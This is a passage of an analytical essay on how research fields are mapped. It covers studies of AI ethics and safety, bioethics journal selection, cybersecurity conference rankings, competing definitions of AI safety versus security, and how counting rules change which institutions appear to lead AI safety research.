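- compartmentalised coexistence, in which it sets the two fields' concerns side by side without examining their disagreements
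- critical bridging, in which it faces those disagreements and looks for common ground

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read each paper, in full text where available, and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it discussed the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored 3 or 4 on both counted as bridging, and those that scored 1 or 2 on both counted as disengaged.

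The result was 95.4 percent disengagement. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 were examples of coexistence, 59 of bridging and 32 of confrontation.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the high figure for it comes from scores that cannot show intent. A paper on noisy images gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions AI ethics, whether its authors dislike the subject or simply had no reason to discuss it. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Without similar figures for other pairs of fields, it is unclear whether these proportions are unusual.

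The researchers checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, along with 100 disengaged papers. Agreement with the model was modest, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

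The sample of 100 is also too small to show how many examples of the rare modes the model missed. Even if the sample contained none, as many as 3 percent of the disengaged papers could belong to other modes. That would be about 100 papers, compared with the 163 already found.

Ethics papers were confrontational more than four times as often as safety papers (1.48 percent versus 0.34 percent). One ethics paper, for example, argued that people who worry about losing control of AI assume that systems work better than they often do. Safety papers more often belonged to the coexistence and bridging modes.

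This asymmetry may come partly from the sampling. The ethics corpus includes everything in the two conferences' proceedings, whereas safety papers had to show a clear need for safe AI algorithms to be included. An essay written mainly to dismiss AI ethics would probably have failed this test. Safety researchers also argue with their critics on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the corpus may not capture these exchanges.

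Values were the most common point of contact between the two fields. About 31 percent of both bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning as a way to reduce risk, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. Some bridging papers used a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to explore whose values the model should follow. Some confrontational papers expressed doubt that anyone could combine conflicting values into a single target. Robustness methods appeared in 20 percent of disengaged papers but in no bridging or confrontational ones.

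### The case for working on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for joint work on shared problems, not for merging the two communities or reconciling their moral and political beliefs. When the fields work separately, researchers can miss problems that fall between them or reinvent ideas that the other field already has.

Their clearest example is conflict between safeguards. One paper in their collection reports that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Another proves that it is harder to train a system to be both robust and private than to be only one of the two. A team that measured only toxicity or only robustness could miss these effects. Researchers from the two fields could study such conflicts systematically and find out who is harmed.

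They also see an opening in evaluation, where researchers on both sides doubt that popular tests measure what people say they measure. An ethics researcher may point out that a benchmark shows what a model does but not how it affects the people who use it. A safety researcher may find that a probe meant to detect truthfulness inside a model instead detects something simpler, such as whether a sentence contains "not". A shared account of what such tests can establish would help both.

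Open models are more contentious. Safety researchers worry that anyone can misuse a model whose weights are public, while ethics researchers worry about who controls a closed model and who can afford it. Joint technical work could clarify the trade-off, but it wouldn't settle how much central control is justified. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recommend joint research on public oversight of companies racing each other, and on groups of AI systems that may fail together even if each is safe alone. Only six papers in the three rare modes discussed such collective failures.

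The overlap in topics makes this programme plausible, but it doesn't show that joint teams would do better than separate ones. Showing that would require comparing their results on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also accept that some disagreements may be irreconcilable, and that bridging could weaken AI governance where open confrontation would serve it better.

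## What bioethics shows about choosing journals

Bioethics deals with ethical questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as when doctors may stop treatment or what researchers must tell volunteers in a drug trial. Like AI safety, it draws people from several professions. In *Chapter Introduction*, the opening of a history of British bioethics, Wilson describes how philosophers, lawyers and social scientists came to discuss and help regulate matters once left to doctors and scientists. In the United States, theologians were also prominent.

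Bioethics writing is scattered across many fields and types of publication. The National Library of Medicine's *Introduction to Health Services Research* describes a bioethics database that covered medicine, nursing, law, biology, philosophy, religion and the behavioural sciences, and included newspaper articles and court decisions. Several researchers have mapped this literature by choosing a short list of core journals, and their results show how much a single journal can affect the findings.

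### Nine journals and the rise of empirical research

In *Empirical research in bioethical journals*, Borry, Schotsmans and Dierickx examined 4,029 research articles published in nine journals between 1990 and 2003 to see whether bioethicists were doing more empirical research. They counted an article as empirical if its authors had collected and analysed data with social science methods, such as surveys or interviews. They found 435 such articles, or 10.8 percent, and the yearly share rose from 5.4 to 15.4 percent.

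To qualify, a journal had to deal explicitly with ethics in health care and biomedicine, still be active in 2003, and appear on all four of the journal lists the researchers compared. They then left out two journals because no Belgian library had them for the full period.

One of the nine journals, *Nursing Ethics*, published about 9 percent of all the articles but a third of the empirical ones. Without it, the empirical share for the whole period would fall from 10.8 to 7.9 percent. The effect on the trend is larger. In 2003, *Nursing Ethics* published 27 of about 53 empirical articles. Without them, that year's share would have been roughly 8.7 percent, and the rise since 1990 would have been about three percentage points instead of ten. Borry and colleagues still found a significant increase when they repeated their statistical test without the journal.

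Wangmo, Hauri and colleagues (2018), in *An update on the “empirical turn” in bioethics*, studied the same nine journals from 2004 to 2015. The empirical share reached 18.1 percent of 5,567 papers, but two journals published 89.4 percent of the empirical work. Keeping the same list made the two periods comparable, but it left out any new journals.

Database searches had given a much higher figure. In *The scope of empirical research in bioethics*, Sugarman and Faden searched Bioethicsline, a specialist index, and found that 855 of the 3,292 journal articles they retrieved, or 26 percent, were empirical. But they had designed the search to catch as many empirical articles as possible, so the 26 percent is the precision of their search and is weak evidence of what share of bioethics is empirical.

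Sugarman later searched Medline, a database of medical literature, by keyword and arrived at about 25 percent. Borry and colleagues considered this an overestimate, because nobody had read the results to check that they were about ethics and reported research. But their figure leaves out medical journals, where a physician who surveyed patients about consent might well publish. They also could not tell whether people were doing more empirical research or journals had become more willing to print it. In 1997, for example, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* issued its first guidelines for submitting such work.

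### How American is bioethics?

For *How international is bioethics?* (2006), the same three researchers recorded where the first author of each of the 4,029 articles worked. The United States accounted for 59.3 percent and Britain for 13.5 percent, and no other country had more than 4 percent.

The American share was 93.9 percent in the *Journal of Clinical Ethics* but only 16.5 percent in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which has its editorial office in Britain. Leaving out the *Journal of Clinical Ethics* would lower the American share of the whole corpus to about 53 percent, while leaving out the *Journal of Medical Ethics* would raise it to about 69 percent. The results would differ by about 16 points even though the two lists share seven of their eight journals.

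Borry and colleagues named five important journals that did not meet their selection criteria, including the *American Journal of Bioethics* and *Developing World Bioethics*. The German journal *Ethik in der Medizin* also failed the criteria, although the researchers had not meant to restrict the study to English.

A search of the wider literature may have a similar geographical bias. *Global health ethics* covers 172 articles on a subject that concerns poor countries at least as much as rich ones, yet 88 percent of them had authors only from high-income countries. The search covered only articles in English, which may explain part of this.

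### Seven journals chosen by experts

To choose journals for *Half a century of bioethics and philosophy of medicine*, Bystranowski, Dranseika and Żuradzki (2022) asked teachers and researchers, mainly through a philosophy mailing list, to name five key journals. The three researchers thought that a list they chose themselves would reflect their own preferences. Twenty-seven people answered and named 28 journals. Bystranowski and colleagues kept the seven named most often because mentions dropped clearly after that.

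*Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics* made the list with votes from only seven people. The request also specified general journals, which may have counted against *Nursing Ethics*. Only four of the seven journals on the list had been among Borry and colleagues' nine. Borry and colleagues had named the other three as important but excluded them.

The corpus held about 19,450 texts from 1971 to early 2021. Bystranowski and colleagues analyzed it with a topic model, an algorithm that finds sets of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. They tried ten versions, with between 30 and 120 topics, and judged that 100 gave the clearest results. They interpreted 91 of these as subjects in bioethics, such as euthanasia or genetic testing. A second algorithm sorted the 91 into eight clusters, and they then moved ten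 topics by hand where the grouping looked accidental.

These corrections affected what they call perhaps their most striking result. Three clusters on the health system and medical research (patients and research participants, physicians and researchers, and institutions) together made up 39.5 percent of the corpus, while the other five made up 37.9 percent. But they had moved the topic "autonomy", at 1.37 percent, into the patients cluster. If they had left it where the algorithm put it, among philosophy of medicine topics, the other five clusters would have been ahead by about one percentage point. The move is easy to defend, since patients' autonomy matters a great deal in clinical ethics, but the comparison is too close to support a strong conclusion.

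The largest topic was health insurance, and all ten of its most typical papers were about the United States. Bystranowski and colleagues connect this American focus with the field's American origins. The choice of journals probably contributed, because the *American Journal of Bioethics* and the *Hastings Center Report*, both based in the United States, supplied 45 percent of the texts. The *American Journal of Bioethics* also prints many short commentaries on its main articles, so one debate can add many texts. When the researchers excluded texts under 2,300 words, eight of the twenty sharpest rises in a topic were no longer in the top twenty.

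The study also can't show whether a subject that declined in the seven journals declined elsewhere. Health law fell from 4.04 percent of the corpus in 1976–1985 to 1.27 percent in 2011–2020, but the researchers suggest that such papers may have moved to legal journals.

### What a wider search finds

*A worldwide itinerary of research ethics in science* used a Scopus search for work on research ethics, which returned results from 1,516 sources. The table lists the ten sources with the most articles.

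| Source | Articles | Among Borry's nine | Among Bystranowski's seven |
|---|---:|---|---|
| *Nursing Ethics* | 195 | Yes | No |
| *Journal of Medical Ethics* | 99 | Yes | Yes |
| *BMC Medical Ethics* | 84 | No | No |
| *Bioethics* | 71 | Yes | Yes |
| *Science and Engineering Ethics* | 57 | No | No |
| *BMJ Open* | 50 | No | No |
| *Journal of Business Ethics* | 38 | No | No |
| *Social Science and Medicine* | 34 | No | No |
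| *Developing World Bioethics* | 31 | No | No |
| *Journal of Advanced Nursing* | 30 | No | No |

Research ethics and bioethics only partly overlap, which is probably why a business journal appears. Still, the journal with by far the most articles is missing from the experts' list.

Literature reviews are even more scattered. *Current state of ethics literature synthesis* examined 84 reviews of writing on ethical topics, and 59 of them were the only one in their journal. By its counts, at most ten of the 84 appeared in Bystranowski and colleagues' seven journals, and at most 18 in Borry and colleagues' nine. A later study, *Systematic reviews of empirical literature on bioethical topics*, similarly found that only 18 percent of 76 reviews were in medical ethics or ethics journals. Core journals probably publish a larger share of philosophical essays than of systematic reviews, since medical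 and nursing researchers use the review format more.

A wide search takes in more irrelevant work, and narrowing it can change the corpus drastically. *Ethics in Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation* used a keyword search of Web of Science that returned 917 records after limits on date, document type and citation index. More specific ethics terms and some exclusions cut these to 110, one of which was about rehabilitating animals. The paper warns against treating the remaining 109 as the whole of rehabilitation ethics.

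A list of core journals mainly captures what bioethicists discuss with one another, while a database search also finds work by nurses, doctors and health researchers who write about ethics but aren't part of that discussion. Anyone ranking topics or countries in bioethics has to decide whether to count that work.

### How bioethicists gained authority

In *The History and Future of Bioethics*, the sociologist John Evans gives a historical explanation of why governments and hospitals came to consult bioethicists, something article counts don't explain. He draws on Andrew Abbott's theory that professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning a recognised right to deal with a certain kind of problem. In Abbott's account, each profession defends its claim with a body of abstract knowledge that it can apply to new cases, as doctors do with medical science.

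Evans summarises the history in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*. Around 1960, scientists thought they would soon be able to clone people and alter human genes. Most of the public saw the ethics of this as a matter for theologians, who debated scientists before a general audience. The theologians argued about ends, such as what medicine is for and what makes someone human. By the early 1970s many of them had dropped openly religious language but still argued about ends.

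The audience for ethical advice then shifted to government commissions, university research boards and hospital committees, which wanted settled rules they could apply to one case after another. A research board can't reopen the question of what a human being is each time it reviews an experiment. Principlism suited these bodies well because it judges every proposal by the same four principles of respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A new profession, the bioethicists, specialised in applying such principles. Accounts differ on whether theologians lost interest or were shut out.

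On this account, secular thinkers who wanted to argue about ends didn't fit in either, so religious language was not the main obstacle. The Louisville Institute's *Playing God?*, a summary of Evans's early research, reports that some secular styles of argument had also declined. It links the change to a shift in funding and legitimacy from voluntary organisations to the state.

Evans divides today's bioethics into four jurisdictions. In three (research ethics, advice in hospitals, and public policy), participants mostly take the ends as given. In the fourth, which he calls cultural bioethics, participants try to persuade the public about which ends to pursue, and he thinks theologians can still do well there.

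The bioethicists' influence on public policy also weakened. According to a Commonweal review of Evans's book, early federal commissions caused little controversy, but conservatives attacked some later ones and liberals attacked President George W. Bush's. Religious believers who could not get a hearing among bioethicists turned to political activism.

### Objections to Evans's account

In *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe (2003) admired Evans's earlier book on human genetic engineering but objected to how it sorted people. Evans had analysed citations and grouped authors into professions. According to Wolpe, Evans counted nobody who argued about ends as a bioethicist. This excluded Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most bioethicists regard as founders of the field, and Leon Kass, who chaired Bush's commission. If Wolpe is right, Evans's finding that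 bioethicists argue only about means is partly true by definition. Sorting authors by job or training before looking at how they argued would avoid this.

Wolpe also pointed out that the commissions' language differed little from that of the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. Both documents are older than the commissions, which makes it harder to credit the commissions with a new style of argument. He thought that in a democracy, debates about ultimate ends may belong in newspapers and pulpits rather than in public commissions. Here he was defending what happened more than offering a different account of how it happened.

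In *Playing God?*, a review of the same book, Ritola argued that Evans paid too little attention to the wider growth of applied ethics and to whether the arguments were good. "Playing God" could mean any interference with nature, which people do every day, or something supernatural, which they could never do. Commission members might have dropped the phrase because it was unclear, regardless of who was competing for jurisdiction.

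### What the maps and the history can each show

The topic model can't show whether theologians lost influence. Religion's share of the seven journals fell only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.75 percent. But as Bystranowski and colleagues explain, the model can't distinguish authors who reason from a religious tradition from those who merely study it or think it irrelevant. The corpus also starts in 1971, after the years when theologians were most prominent, and it leaves out theology journals.

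Research committees are among the largest topics in the corpus, and nine of the ten most typical papers discuss American rules. These findings fit Evans's claim that official bodies became important consumers of bioethics, but they don't show that those bodies took bioethicists' advice or that theologians lost out as a result. Evans's history addresses these questions more directly, but his detailed citation evidence covers only the debate over genetic engineering.

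Neither kind of study shows that anyone gained authority because a mapper chose certain journals. In Evans's account, the decisive changes came with the commissions and committees of the 1970s, decades before Borry and colleagues counted articles. Bioethics therefore illustrates well how journal lists change a map of a field, but it offers little evidence that people use such maps for boundary-work.

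### One likeness to AI safety and one difference

Researchers mapping bioethics and AI safety have let insiders define the core of each field. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, a follow-up that reused the seven-journal corpus, explicitly defines bioethics as what appears in the journals that researchers in the field find most influential. The two doctoral students who collected 200 AI safety papers similarly relied on the field's own reading lists. Both methods show what a community values but can miss people outside it who work on the same problems, such as nurses in bioethics and university engineers in AI safety.

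Unlike AI safety, bioethics had its own indexers early on. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics published the *Bibliography of bioethics* from 1975 to 2009. It also produced Bioethicsline for the National Library of Medicine. *A four-part working bibliography of neuroethics* describes how Bioethicsline's ethics terms became part of the library's standard subject headings and its records moved into PubMed, a free medical database, in 2000. *Non-empirical methods for ethics research on digital technologies in medicine* took its journals from a commercial index's ready-made "Medical Ethics" category. Someone mapping bioethics can therefore check a list of core journals against subject headings that other people assigned for other purposes. arXiv has no such category for AI safety, and ETO had to write a definition and label papers by hand before it could test its count.

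## What cybersecurity shows about ranking venues

Unlike AI safety, cybersecurity has both an arXiv category, "Cryptography and Security", and broad agreement among its researchers on the leading conferences. But the field still has no settled definition, and a map based on those conferences looks very different from one based on the category.

### Three names for overlapping subjects

People often use "computer security", "information security" and "cybersecurity" as synonyms, but each also has a narrower meaning. Computer security is a technical discipline whose researchers look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) and try to keep data private, unaltered and available to the right users. Information security is partly a branch of management, and covers how an organisation protects its information through staff training, access rules and software. Governments tend to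 speak of cybersecurity, which for them includes defending power grids and responding to hacking by other states. Published definitions of cybersecurity differ on whether it covers accidents and natural hazards as well as deliberate attacks.

The choice of search term can change which country seems to lead a field. Dunn Cavelty (2018), in *Cybersecurity Research Meets Science and Technology Studies*, searched Web of Science and Scopus for publications up to the end of 2016. The United States led for "cybersecurity", the term Western governments favour, with 63 percent of the records in one database and 75 percent in the other. China led for "information security", the term Russia and China prefer, with 25 and 23 percent, compared with 11 and 18 percent for the United States.

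The technical and political uses of the word "cybersecurity" can also imply conflicting aims. Computer scientists generally want to fix vulnerabilities, while a government that hopes to break into a rival's networks has a reason to leave some unfixed.

### How four conferences came to stand for the field

Security researchers publish mainly at conferences. Four of these attract the most attention, according to Demir, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Four decades of security and privacy research*:

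- the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy
- the USENIX Security Symposium
- the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS)
- the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS)

Two well-known sets of statistics rely on this list. The website *Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings) ranks university departments by their professors' papers at selective conferences. For computer security, it groups CCS, IEEE and USENIX together and lists NDSS separately below them. EURECOM's *System Security Circus* (2022), which Davide Balzarotti compiles, covers all four conferences.

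CSRankings and the Circus also credit institutions differently. According to EURECOM, CSRankings credits all of a professor's papers to their current university, whereas the Circus credits each paper to the institution where the professor worked at the time. A department can therefore rise in CSRankings by hiring a prolific researcher, without publishing anything new.

Demir and colleagues used a longer list of eleven conferences, with about 13,000 papers. By their figures, the four best-known conferences published only 51 percent of these papers. They did not rank institutions, because the Circus already had, so anyone looking for the leading institutions must still rely on the shorter list.

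### How concentrated is the research?

The Circus shows that in every five-year period ending between 2000 and 2014, the ten institutions with the most papers were all American. TU Darmstadt in Germany entered the top ten in 2015. By 2022 half the top ten were outside the United States, and the top three institutions for that year alone were CISPA in Germany, ETH Zurich in Switzerland and Tsinghua University in China. Researchers based in the United States still contributed to roughly 70 percent of the accepted papers.

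Newcomers seem to find it hard to get a paper accepted without an experienced co-author. Only 4 percent of accepted papers had no author who had published at the four conferences before. Team size could explain part of this. If half of all authors were newcomers and teams formed at random, a quarter of two-author papers would have only newcomers as authors, but only about 3 percent of five-author papers would.

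More recent figures come from HexHive's *An overview of the Systems Circus* (2026), which covers top-tier security conferences.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 300 | 1,221 |
| Authors | 1,003 | 4,547 |
| Average papers by each of the 50 most prolific authors | 4.32 | 8.54 |

The fifty most prolific authors now write about twice as many papers each, but their share of all authorships (counting each author of each paper once) fell from about 16 to 7 percent because the number of authors more than quadrupled. Whether the field has become more concentrated depends on the measure, since the top fifty are now a more exclusive group: they were 5 percent of authors in 2015 but only 1 percent in 2025.

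### What the short list leaves out

ETO counts cybersecurity articles across its whole database, and its figures put the United States behind both China and India.

| Papers counted | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four leading conferences, 2022 | About 70% | Not given |
| ETO's cybersecurity articles, 2019–2024 | 14% | 18% |
| The most cited tenth of ETO's articles, 2019–2024 | 23% | 26% |

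ETO's country figures imply a total of about 260,000 articles. HexHive lists 4,351 papers at top-tier security conferences in the same six years, less than 2 percent of that total.

The leading institutions change too. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* reported that eight of the ten most productive institutions from 2017 to 2022 were Chinese. ETO was surprised that MIT and Carnegie Mellon were missing, and suggested they might rank higher on other measures, such as average citations or research funding. In the newer data, the State Grid Corporation of China has the most articles of any company, with 693. Microsoft is second with 392, but its articles average 48 citations, compared with six for State Grid's.

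Rankings that count only certain venues can miss much of a field's most cited work. When Dunn Cavelty looked up the most cited cybersecurity publications in October 2017, the top ten in both databases were all about electricity grids or industrial control systems. Most had appeared in engineering journals, which neither CSRankings nor the Circus counts.

A conference list also leaves out most social science. Dunn Cavelty found that 31 percent of the cybersecurity records in Web of Science, and 18 percent in Scopus, were labelled social science, though many also had a technical label. Some of this work dealt with management, such as how companies and governments share information about attacks, and some with whether states would fight wars through computer networks. *Mapping the Role of Social Sciences in Cybersecurity Research* (2025) later analysed 8,330 articles from Scopus and found links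 with ethics, psychology, education and law.

Adding the top political science journals would recover very little of this. Of the three Dunn Cavelty checked, *International Organization* and *World Politics* had published no articles on cybersecurity, and *International Security* had published eight. Research that falls between two disciplines can be missing from the most prestigious venues of both.

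### The case for a short list

CSRankings' *FAQ* defends its method mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. The influential US News rankings rely on surveys of department heads, so they measure reputation. Citation counts can be manipulated, and some universities have told their staff to cite one another. It is much harder to publish many papers at conferences that reject most submissions. CSRankings also publishes its data and code, so critics can check the results.

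The FAQ adds that papers at selective conferences receive more citations on average than papers elsewhere. Demir and colleagues likewise found that publication at a top-ranked conference significantly affected citation counts. The higher counts could be partly because more people read those proceedings, so they do not prove that the papers are better.

A short list of venues can miss most of the influential work even if selection is a good sign of quality. The most cited tenth of ETO's articles from 2019 to 2024 contains about 26,000 articles, roughly six times as many as HexHive's conferences published. At least five-sixths of these highly cited articles must therefore have appeared elsewhere, so the list has low recall for influential research, though its precision may be high.

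In *a few thoughts on csrankings org* (2017), a computer security researcher objected that papers outside the listed conferences received no credit, which penalised people whose work did not suit those conferences' programme committees. At the time, CSRankings allowed only three conferences per field, so it did not count NDSS. The researcher also disliked the rule that divides credit equally among a paper's authors, because it favours theoretical work, which usually has smaller teams. CSRankings replies that without this rule, people could inflate their scores by adding names to papers.

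One reader of the post thought that acceptance rates below 30 percent were a decent sign of quality. Another said that the rankings were useless for computational biology, where nearly everyone publishes in journals, and that little-known departments appeared in them because one member had a conference paper.

The biologist's objection applies strongly to AI safety, whose researchers also publish on forums and company websites. CSRankings has no AI safety category and would add one only if at least 50 major research universities had published at the area's top conferences within ten years. Someone would first have to decide which conferences those were.

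### Learning from arXiv's labels

CSET found cybersecurity papers for ETO without choosing any venues. It used arXiv papers and their subject labels to train SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, to recognise cybersecurity research from titles and abstracts. It then ran the model on the other English-language records in its database and found 507,828 cybersecurity papers published since 2010.

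The model had a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 75 percent, so the corrected total would be about 542,000. ETO's AI safety classifier scored about as well in its own test. But different people set the standard for each, so the similar scores do not make the two counts equally reliable.

Thousands of authors and arXiv's editors had labelled cybersecurity papers for their own purposes, so another team that trained a model on those labels should get a similar count. For AI safety, ETO had to supply both the definition and the labels. A team that started from a different definition could reach a very different total, even with an equally accurate classifier.

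The cybersecurity count is therefore easier to reproduce, but it may not be more complete. arXiv mainly hosts papers in science, mathematics and computing, so a model trained on its labels may not recognise a political scientist's article on cyberwar. If the test papers also came from arXiv, the 75 percent recall would not reflect such omissions.

arXiv's category also puts cryptography together with the rest of security. ETO's count should therefore include papers on the mathematics of encryption, which CSRankings treats as a separate area. Demir and colleagues left out cryptography conferences altogether because they considered them too theoretical. An established label saves mappers from drawing their own boundary, but they have to accept the one that comes with it.

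### Work that both fields claim

*Top-100 Security Papers* ranks Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of how well neural networks resist attack as the most cited paper from the top security conferences, with 9,843 citations by September 2024. Toner and Acharya classified research on this problem as AI safety. Their count of AI safety research would fall by 35 percent without their two clusters on adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data.

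Cybersecurity and AI safety overlap less than a list of topics might suggest. ETO's *Hot topics in cybersecurity research* found 14 large, fast-growing research clusters, six of which also involved AI. Some of that work uses AI to protect ordinary computers, for example by detecting intruders or spam, and has little to do with AI safety. Other work protects AI systems themselves, and whether it counts as AI safety is disputed.

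Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish safety from security by intent in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They illustrate the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message by accident, which Bob can detect with a checksum, a short value calculated from the message. But an attacker who changes the message can also recalculate the checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Likewise, they assign unfamiliar data and misunderstood goals to safety, and deliberate attacks such as data poisoning to security.

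This rule is easy to apply to a paper on stolen models but harder to apply when researchers design an attack only to learn about a model's general weaknesses. Vocabulary can also mislead someone mapping the field. Lin and colleagues cite *Natural Adversarial Examples* under safety because nobody altered the photographs it introduced, ImageNet-A, to fool a model. A keyword search for "adversarial" would probably put the paper under security.

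*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, and the paper proposes separate terms. Safety would mean that a system does not harm its surroundings, and security that the surroundings do not harm the system. If someone openly asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gets it, Lin and colleagues would probably call this a security problem, because the misuse is deliberate. But it is a safety problem under the direction-of-harm rule, because nobody attacked the chatbot.

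Proposals differ on how safety relates to security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include the whole security analysis. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* associates safety with the consequences of a failure and security with the protection of particular parts or properties of a system. On this view, a jailbreak that reveals only information available in any library could be a security failure with little effect on safety.

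*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) separates safety from security by whom the protection serves, and rejects a fixed border based on intent. Protection counts as safety if it is accountable to society, and as security if it is accountable to whoever owns the system and sets its rules. By this test, companies' safety frameworks for managing severe risks look more like security. Meta, for example, promises in its framework to keep catastrophic risks within "acceptable levels", but Meta itself decides which levels are acceptable.

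Relabeling work as "AI security" would not settle its scope. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and refocused it on national security and crime. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from hackers or dealing with AI's effects on national security. It calls for standard terms, and ranks this ninth among its priorities by cost-effectiveness.

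The choice of rule could change existing counts. In the study of three machine learning conferences, counting adversarial robustness and red-teaming as security rather than safety would remove a quarter of the safety papers.

ETO avoids this choice by labelling each subject separately, so a paper on data poisoning can count as both AI safety and cybersecurity. Adding the two totals would count such papers twice, but anyone can use ETO's published labels to find them and report the AI safety total with and without them.

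## Who gains authority from each boundary

Anyone who uses a map of AI safety research to choose grant recipients or expert witnesses will probably start with its list of leading institutions. That list depends on which papers the mapper included and how the mapper divided credit for them.

### How counting rules reorder the leaders

ETO has published two sets of AI safety rankings, each covering six years, with five years in common. It credits an article to a country if at least one author worked there, so one article can count for several countries. "Highly cited" articles are the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations.

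| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
| Organisations with the most articles | Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the leaders | Google, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford |
| Leaders among highly cited articles | Google, then Stanford and MIT | Carnegie Mellon |
| American share of articles | 40% | 30% |
| American share of highly cited articles | 58% | 44% |
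| Chinese share of articles | 12% | 12% |
| European share of articles | 19% | 18% |

In the earlier data, counting only highly cited articles moved Google into first place. In the later data, Google had the most articles overall, but the same filter put Carnegie Mellon first. People can therefore quote accurate figures from this table to support either the view that companies lead the field or the view that universities do.

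Much of the fall in the American share, from 40 percent of 30,000 articles to 30 percent of 45,000, may come from missing country data in ETO's records. American output rose by about 1,500 articles, from 12,000 to 13,500, while the number of other articles rose by about 13,500. China and Europe kept roughly the same shares, so most of the relative gain went to other countries or to articles with no recorded country, which ETO warns about.

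ETO's data for 2019–2024 include 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21 percent, which makes the fall harder to believe. This window replaces 2018 with 2024, so if the counts were comparable, American researchers would have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018, even though the field had grown several times over. Incomplete records for 2024 could explain part of this, and changes in ETO's sources could explain more. A reader who charted the three percentages together might conclude that the United States had lost half its share in two years.

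The count of papers at three machine learning conferences shows the effect of crediting rules more directly, because it applies two rules to the same papers. Its compilers searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match and picked the one organisation that had presumably led the work. Under this rule, the training programme MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When the compilers instead credited each organisation with every paper that had an author affiliated with it, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

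The way the ranking chooses a leading organisation for each paper favours training programmes. A company gets the credit only if its staff lead the paper, whereas MATS, a training programme, can get it from a mention in the acknowledgements. The compilers admit that the model credited Mila with too many papers, and estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations. Only six papers separate first place from third, so the order could easily be wrong. An organisation missing from the list could not appear in the ranking, however much it published, and about 1,700 of the roughly 2,300 papers had no confirmed link to any organisation on the list.

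Universities rank higher when institutions are measured by collaboration rather than by number of papers. *What holds AI safety together*, a paper by doctoral students, ranked the institutions in the 200 papers it studied by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it works with others that also score highly. Elite universities ranked highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced the most papers but ranked much lower, and the paper described them as insular.

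A paper written by ten Anthropic employees adds to Anthropic's output without linking it to another institution. If one of the ten worked at Berkeley instead, the students' formula would link the two institutions with a strength of ln(1 + 9 × 1), or 2.3. With five authors from each, the strength would be ln(1 + 5 × 5), or 3.3. The measure is therefore higher for teams that mix employers, and is a weak indicator of how much safety research a company does.

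Training programmes complicate this ranking too. A doctoral researcher who spends a summer at MATS may list only a university on the resulting paper. The students' method would credit the university, while the compilers of the conference count could credit MATS. After readers raised this, the students accepted that their method might exaggerate the universities' importance and promised to check.

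They also found that people with several affiliations connect much of the network. These people made up less than 10 percent of authors but over 60 percent of the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Part of this follows from the measure itself. Anyone with only one paper in the corpus scores zero, because that person's co-authors are already linked to one another, whereas a researcher who changed employers between papers has at least two papers. Comparing these researchers with others who wrote as many papers but didn't change employers would show whether the change itself matters.

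### Citations and the choice of rivals

Companies look much stronger when research is measured by citations. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They divided credit by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

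| Generative AI research, January 2020 to March 2025 | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the six universities. Only Google DeepMind also had more papers than any of them.

Strauss and colleagues say they chose the eleven institutions for their significant contributions, but give no numerical rule. Tsinghua was fifth in ETO's later ranking and Oxford was in the top ten for highly cited articles, yet neither was among the eleven. Adding them would have raised the academic total, and adding another company would have raised the corporate total, so comparisons between individual institutions are safer than comparisons between universities and companies. The statement that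 corporations now carry out the "vast preponderance" of AI research also fits poorly with a sample in which universities wrote 70 percent of the papers.

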